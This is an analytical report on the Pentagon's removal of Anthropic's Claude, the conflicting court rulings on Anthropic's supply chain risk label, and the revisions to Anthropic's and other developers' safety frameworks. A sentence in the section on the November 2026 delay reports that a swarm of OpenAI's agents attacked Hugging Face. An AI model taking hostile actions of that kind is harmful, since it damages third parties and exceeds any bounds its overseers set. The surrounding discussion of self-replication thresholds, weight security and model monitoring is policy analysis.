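The Pentagon had to replace Claude during a war. An analyst quoted by Semafor predicted that removing it would be "painful" because the military had built the model deeply into its systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (March 17, 2026).

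Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. Hegseth boasted that he had kicked Anthropic out "forever". On September 10, more than a week after the 180-day deadline, Michael put the figure at about 90% (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Palantir's Maven work had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The removal took about seven months, rather than the six Trump had allowed.

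OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took over much of the work. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, since he had led the negotiations and written the case against Anthropic. He also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever supplied it. The dispute pushed the Pentagon to fix a weakness that could have hurt it anyway, for example if its only supplier had fallen behind.

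One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is weak evidence of the harm from removing Claude, because the official was comparing it with GenAI.mil, where Claude had never been available. The official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as building AI agents or using the system inside an email inbox.

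The government remained interested in Anthropic's newer models. In April 2026, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic was also discussing further cooperation with the White House. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was still divided in September, and that the Pentagon stood by its ban despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

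## The court cases over Anthropic's supply chain risk label

Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk twice on March 3, 2026, under two statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in the federal district court in San Francisco and petitioned the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. It won the first case in August and lost the second in September, so the Pentagon can still enforce a ban.

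### The two statutes

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that the global trade in computer equipment left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the head of any federal agency a similar power.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from or otherwise "manipulate" a product, so as to deny or disrupt its function |
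| Notice | The Pentagon must tell Congress, including which milder measures it considered. The statute requires no advance notice to the supplier | The supplier gets notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, or afterwards if national security is urgently at stake |
| What the label bars | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or through a contractor | Supplying products for the agency's covered purchases, directly or through a contractor |
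| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Before excluding a supplier under either law, the official must find in writing that doing so is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days from the notice to go to court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

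Much of the split between the courts comes from differences in how the two laws define supply chain risk. The older law uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", which suggest an enemy, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer law uses "any person" and "manipulate", which could describe an ordinary supplier.

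### Judge Lin's injunction

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. It barred the government from enforcing the § 3252 label, Trump's order to every federal agency, and Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded" a potential adversary on such grounds.

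The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's post on February 27. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on April 2, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

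### The August judgment

Lin decided the case on August 27 without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Her judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California began with how little the Pentagon had written down. Emil Michael's four-page memorandum was the only analysis behind the label. All but one of the supporting documents dated from March 2 or 3, after Hegseth had announced the result, or came from the litigation. The exception, a vendor's preliminary report of February 26, contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

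The government's explanation also changed during the case. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers said real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. She read the law as aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, while Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Many software suppliers could put something harmful in an update, and in her view Anthropic differed from them because it had asked questions and criticized the Pentagon in public.

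The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to prevent a hasty decision. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss the milder measures he had considered. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganization had given his office that job, but the regulations still assigned it to the intelligence official.

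### The finding of retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove it would have responded the same way without the speech.

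The government's lawyers did not dispute the deterrent effect. Lin relied mainly on the officials' words to judge their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael had counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk in his memorandum. Lin also found no mention in the record of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, although Anthropic had kept the same two limits for about two years.

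The government replied that it would have made the same assessment even if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this partly because government lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. She took them to be conceding that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. That inference is a little strained, since Hegseth had told Anthropic that it could avoid the label by accepting the terms. The officials' references to Anthropic's public statements are better evidence against the government's claim.

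At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by punishing Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. She saw no emergency that could excuse this, because the Pentagon had tested the version of Claude it was using and controlled when any new version would go into service.

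### What Anthropic won

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the § 3252 label and Hegseth's order set aside, and to a permanent injunction against carrying out Trump's directive. The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic, but it had never withdrawn the ban or agreed to a court order against it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly, by declining to renew contracts with companies that ignored it.

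Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on a claim about unauthorized sanctions, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to stop using Claude. But she refused the government even a seven-day delay, because it had already been under the injunction for five months.

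Lin's judgment protects a lab from being punished for publicly arguing for its limits, but does not entitle it to keep the Pentagon as a customer. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

In Washington, Anthropic asked for an emergency stay to suspend the § 4713 label during the case. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

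In its unsigned order, the panel also gave an early sign of how it understood the dispute, describing Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the label. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the passage.

At the May 19 argument, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". It also reports that Henderson, who had been on the panel that refused the stay, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

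Anthropic had far more outside support than the Pentagon. Former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google backed briefs on its side. Rozenshtein did too, although he treated the government's legal arguments fairly favorably in his analysis of the Defense Production Act. Only one outside brief, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, supported the Pentagon.

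### The majority's reasoning and the dissent

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's supply chain risk label in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Rao, and Judge Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an online news report, quotes the main steps of both opinions.

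The majority held that someone can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. It assumed that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." If Anthropic shapes Claude not to perform a function the Pentagon wants, the company can "deny" that function in the statute's sense.

Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that, in this context, "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

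The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others. It also used "any person" instead of the older law's "adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" follows examples that mostly describe attacks, so a reader would normally expect it to cover similar acts. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law pointed to a different kind of threat.

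The majority's reading is also broad. Every software company decides what its product will not do, and many of those decisions deny a customer some function. If motive does not matter, the definition covers nearly all suppliers, and the main protection left is the requirement that the risk be serious enough to justify exclusion. Judges usually defer to the Pentagon on whether a risk is that serious.

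Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. But the majority accepted that Anthropic has control over the model because it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Keeping an old version would avoid that influence, but the court wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

This is a better argument than Michael's original warning about a shutdown in the middle of a battle. A military that needs current AI has to accept new models, and a supplier's values can affect how those models behave. But the Pentagon tests each version first, and Lin had found that the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Lin expected the government to show why its tests might miss a problem, while the majority on the other court let the Pentagon act on the possibility that they would.

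The argument also applies to every AI supplier, since they all train new versions. Henderson said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. Without malice, it is hard to distinguish the company from its competitors except by what it refused to sign.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if the Pentagon distrusted Claude, it could stop buying it rather than label the company a supply chain risk. The majority answered that Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" rather than examine every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors, which would mean delay, expense and uncertainty.

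The Pentagon could not have removed Claude from Palantir's software or other contractors' products just by canceling its own contract. Lin noted that Michael never raised this practical problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules already limit the use of excluded companies as subcontractors.

Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon should normally have heard Anthropic's objections before deciding. It claimed urgency and emailed a notice on March 4. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination itself until March 19. It then submitted its objections, and Hegseth rejected them on June 3. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the company also complained about how late it learned of the rejection.

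The majority ruled that any error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge". It also held that the Pentagon's need to act quickly meant it could satisfy due process by hearing objections afterward. Yet the Pentagon had given itself six months to remove Claude and wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime, which makes the urgency less convincing.

A later hearing may not make up for the lack of an earlier one, because an official who has publicly called his decision "final", as Hegseth had, is less likely to change it than one who has not yet decided. If courts always treat the error as harmless when a later hearing is available, agencies have little reason to give notice first. In August, the D.C. Circuit was stricter in another case, brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The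 court refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference, but it sent the case back to the Pentagon without canceling the listing.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it did not think the advocacy had caused the label. It wrote that the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

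The timing fits this explanation, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term. It also fits Lin's, because the punishment came one day after Amodei publicly refused. The Pentagon probably would not have applied the label without the refusal. It is less clear that the refusal would have been enough without the publicity, particularly since the Pentagon kept working on a deal the day after it signed the determination.

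### Why the results differ

The two courts did not disagree about what § 3252 means. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that law's narrower definition, and held only that those conclusions did not control its reading of the 2018 law. Congress had given the Pentagon two overlapping powers, and the broader one, in the 2018 law, was enough to keep Claude out.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, though they differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which included insults and a ban on unrelated business, and she treated the whole campaign as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one formal exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks much more like a customer's decision about what to buy. But both courts considered the same dispute, and they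 disagreed about why the government acted and whether it had time to hear from the company first.

### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also objected to the lack of advance notice and said the decision conflicted with rulings by the Supreme Court, the D.C. Circuit and Lin.

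The court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but a divided panel and a novel reading of a national security law improve Anthropic's chances. If the court declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

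The government can also continue to contest the San Francisco case, but it would now need to challenge Lin's final judgment. Its paused appeal concerned only the temporary injunction, which that judgment has superseded. Wired expected that appeals in the two cases could take years, according to Bot Mutiny.

### What contractors may still do with Claude

During the San Francisco case, the Justice Department gave up much of what Hegseth had threatened on February 27. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website, lists what its lawyers told the court:

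- Military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, whether for private customers or for other federal agencies.
- The label would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project.
- A contractor with a general license could even use Claude to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The Pentagon might forbid this separately, but not on the basis of the § 3252 label.

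Those statements were about the label that Lin later struck down, and the last one may not apply to the label that survived. In a March analysis, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote that contractors subject to an order under the 2018 law must report a banned product within three business days if they supplied it to the government or used it in performing a contract. They then have ten business days to report how they will deal with it, though they can seek waivers for individual programs. A programming assistant could count as used in performing a contract even if no part of Claude ended up in the finished software.

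Purely commercial use of Claude is safer. In a July update, Mayer Brown (2026) said that both laws focus on the performance of federal contracts, and that the § 4713 label covered only Pentagon contracts, although the statute can support a wider ban. A business with no Pentagon work can use Claude as before.

### What a supplier can still refuse

Under the September ruling, a lab can still refuse to sell, but refusing is more expensive because the Pentagon can respond to a disputed contract term by shutting the lab out of other companies' military work as well as its own. The table applies the majority's reasoning to choices a lab might make, most of which the court did not rule on.

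| The lab's choice | Likely position if the ruling stands |
|---|---|
| It criticizes military AI policy but accepts the Pentagon's terms | The speech is protected, and a label imposed because of it would be unlawful |
| It keeps its limits for private customers only | The current kind of label does not affect those sales |
| It insists on a limit that the Pentagon considers unacceptable | The Pentagon may exclude its product from all military contracts |
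| It trains a model to refuse some lawful military uses | The Pentagon may treat the training as manipulation, whatever the lab's motive |

A lab that both criticizes the Pentagon and refuses a term is in a weaker position than the first row suggests. The government can say it acted because of the refusal rather than the criticism, and the September majority accepted that explanation.

In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the decision troubling and warned that it left contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. The trade group had supported Anthropic in court, so its criticism was predictable, but the uncertainty is real because a supplier cannot easily tell which of its terms a future defense secretary will consider essential.

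Henderson thought the ruling would also weaken whoever replaced Anthropic. She described that company's choice as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning applies especially to OpenAI if it ever uses its filters to block a lawful request. Blocking the request would deny the Pentagon a function, so it would fit the majority's definition more closely than Anthropic's purely contractual limits did.

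## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how safety frameworks get revised

Anthropic could withdraw its pause pledge without anyone else's agreement, whereas the Pentagon had to negotiate to remove the company's limits on military use. Anthropic withdrew the pledge on February 24, 2026, citing competition between AI developers.

### How the pledge worked

Anthropic built the 2023 RSP from if-then commitments. If a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, the company had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, dealt mainly with people of modest resources and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It required stronger defenses against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

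*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the pledge to pause took effect if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company tested its models every three months to detect an approaching threshold, and aimed to leave a wide margin below it.

The pledge could be useful even if it never led to a pause. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the RSP with giving it a reason to build better filters for weapons-related content, because it could not release more capable models without them. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and later said it had done so at reasonable cost, so the pledge was never severely tested at that level. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, which meant that for the most dangerous models it had promised to wait for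 safeguards that nobody had yet specified.

### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was well below each threshold, and it doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months. Under this version, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would trigger more testing but would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

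On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) also listed ways it had fallen short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and used one set that was not designed to establish the required margin. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, which seems plausible for the three-day delay. The weak tests are more worrying, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can keep the pledge to pause from ever applying.

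In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people trying to make weapons were more likely to get around the filters than to obtain stolen weights.

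Anthropic also added some requirements, including thresholds for models that speed up AI research or help state weapons programs. But several revisions made the policy easier to comply with, and the company made at least one of them just as the relevant safeguards came into force.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will pursue its own plans whatever its rivals do, but it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

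| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic stops training or delays release | Anthropic explains the risk and why it thinks the benefits justify it. It must delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| The company's own plans | Safeguards it must have in place at each level | A published roadmap of goals, which it grades but does not treat as binding |
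| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, covering all publicly released models and some internal ones |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert input on assessments | A public review by an independent organization, compulsory only in some cases |

The threshold for automated research shows how much the two sets of plans differ. A model reaches this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even hackers backed by a leading state could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to show that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse the model, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

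Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, to fund unconventional security research, and to examine its models for dangerous tendencies. These projects are substantial, but they are mostly activities, while the recommendations describe a result. Anthropic could complete them all and still have a model that falls short of the standard it recommends.

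The reporting rules are stricter in one respect. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must approve the risk report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little danger because rivals have already released similar ones. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the RSP decide. The company must also acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant.

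Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the company has withheld so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a model. In February, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running trials.

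### When rivals' conduct still binds Anthropic

Appendix A of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework contains what remains of the company's promise to pause. The commitments there depend on what competitors do. In the table, "highly capable" means past the research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment until it can, unless it comes to believe it no longer has a significant lead |
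| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

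Suppose three labs reach the research threshold at about the same time. Anthropic and one rival are careful, but the other rival is not. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one lab is careless. Only the third commitment remains, and it does not require a delay. A single careless competitor is therefore enough to remove the duty to wait, and Anthropic itself judges whether a competitor is careless. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival had the same weakness.

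Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In version 3.1, of April 2, it specified that the research threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. It also said that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and that this had been true under version 3.0. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to choose friendly ones. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, still includes the appendix on competitors.

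The roadmap has had some effect. By April, Anthropic reported that it had started its planned security research projects and finished a study of how its data retention rules affected safety. Starting the projects was a fairly easy goal, but the company replaced it with more detailed goals.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argued in version 3.0 that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while others went on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The lab that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

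The company gave three further reasons. The first was that thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

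Anthropic also said that the US government had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to lead to rules for everyone. It added that a single company might not be able to put the safeguards for later levels in place on its own. It cited a study by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was not currently possible and that meeting it would probably require help from the national security community.

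The last reason is the most persuasive. If a pledge requires a safeguard that no company can build, keeping it means stopping for an unknown length of time. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Admitting that a promise has changed is at least more honest than lowering the standard to keep it in name.

The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic gave up the pledge over something it expected its rivals to do, and before it had sacrificed much to honor it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company could always revise the RSP, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was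 binding itself "to the mast".

Karnofsky's point is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. But if the company could revise the pledge at any time, it could have waited until a rival forced the choice. Outsiders could then have seen which competitor was responsible and what Anthropic would lose by pausing. However, Anthropic would have been rewriting its rules just as they began to constrain it, and few people would have believed its explanation.

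That moment may have been close. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to reach that conclusion with confidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic's strategy encourages other labs to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that those practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei himself says a lab can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully. If so, falling somewhat behind during a pause would not end Anthropic's influence.

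Roger Dearnaley takes the opposite view in a LessWrong comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Assuming that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does, he concludes that it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

His example leaves out how likely Anthropic is to win the race. If its chance is one in three, staying in raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. This gain disappears if Anthropic's presence makes every lab hurry, lowering the chance of a good outcome by seven points. Nobody can measure either effect well. The case for a pause also depends on how rivals would respond, which in Gan's model varies with the size of the prize.

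Both sides also argue mostly about whether Anthropic should leave the race altogether. A pause of a few weeks or months would be a much smaller sacrifice.

### The meeting with Hegseth

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The timing is some evidence that the two are linked, since a company already in a long dispute with the government might want to look less rigid.

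However, dropping the pledge would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the RSP covers catastrophic risks from the models and did not contain the limits he objected to. Anthropic also released the new policy with a first risk report and a roadmap, which must have taken more than a day to prepare. Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in its published explanation.

Politics influenced the decision, since Anthropic listed the "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, but the ultimatum probably had little effect. Internal drafts from before February 24 could show how much it mattered.

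### How other companies revise their frameworks

Other developers' frameworks have also become weaker. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Seven had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

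Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a nonbinding section. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these are counted as changes, the 230 make up about 48% of the total. That figure is less alarming, but new commitments, such as publishing a report, do not necessarily make up for the loss of a commitment to stop.

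Zhu then checked whether the companies had told readers what they were changing. The developers published some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which the companies did not fully announce 252, or 64%. They did not mention 118 of these at all. For the other 134, they referred to the commitment or the general type of change without making clear what had changed. They failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

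Version 3.0 of the RSP was one of the largest revisions. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the previous version and found that Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four, and added 26 new ones. In its post about the new version, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments, but it did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, it never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

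Anthropic is also the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, which mark every edit to the text. It published redlines for version 2.2 and for the small updates after version 3.0, but not for version 3.0 itself, where they would have been most useful to readers.

In an earlier assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria and looked at revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind. They observed that without a changelog, an outsider cannot tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. Zhu's data on the same two companies show why. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, in which it weakened, removed or relocated 43 commitments and strengthened 23.

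Google DeepMind defined one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. It later dropped both the number and the dates, referring only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number, the company has more room to decide that a model hasn't reached the danger level. Its record is mixed, since it weakened 17 commitments and strengthened seven in one revision, then weakened six and strengthened ten in the next.

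These counts give every commitment equal weight, so losing the pause pledge counts the same as narrowing a testing requirement. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, but excluding them only lowers the figure from 75% to 70%.

The larger problem is that AI models did most of the coding. Claude made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases but had also written the rules, and no other person coded the material independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment. They agreed less well with Zhu on whether a company had announced the change, mostly because they distinguished full from partial announcements differently. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than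 the exact figure of 64%. Using Anthropic's model to judge Anthropic's policy is awkward, but the results are not flattering to the company.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Amodei had argued for slowing down in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

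At that point, the only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. It left limits on the pace of progress to agreements between companies and governments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture by the end of November.

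On November 30, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

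Separately, Anthropic had found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve them. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. In what it called an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

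Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Investors did not seem worried, since the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

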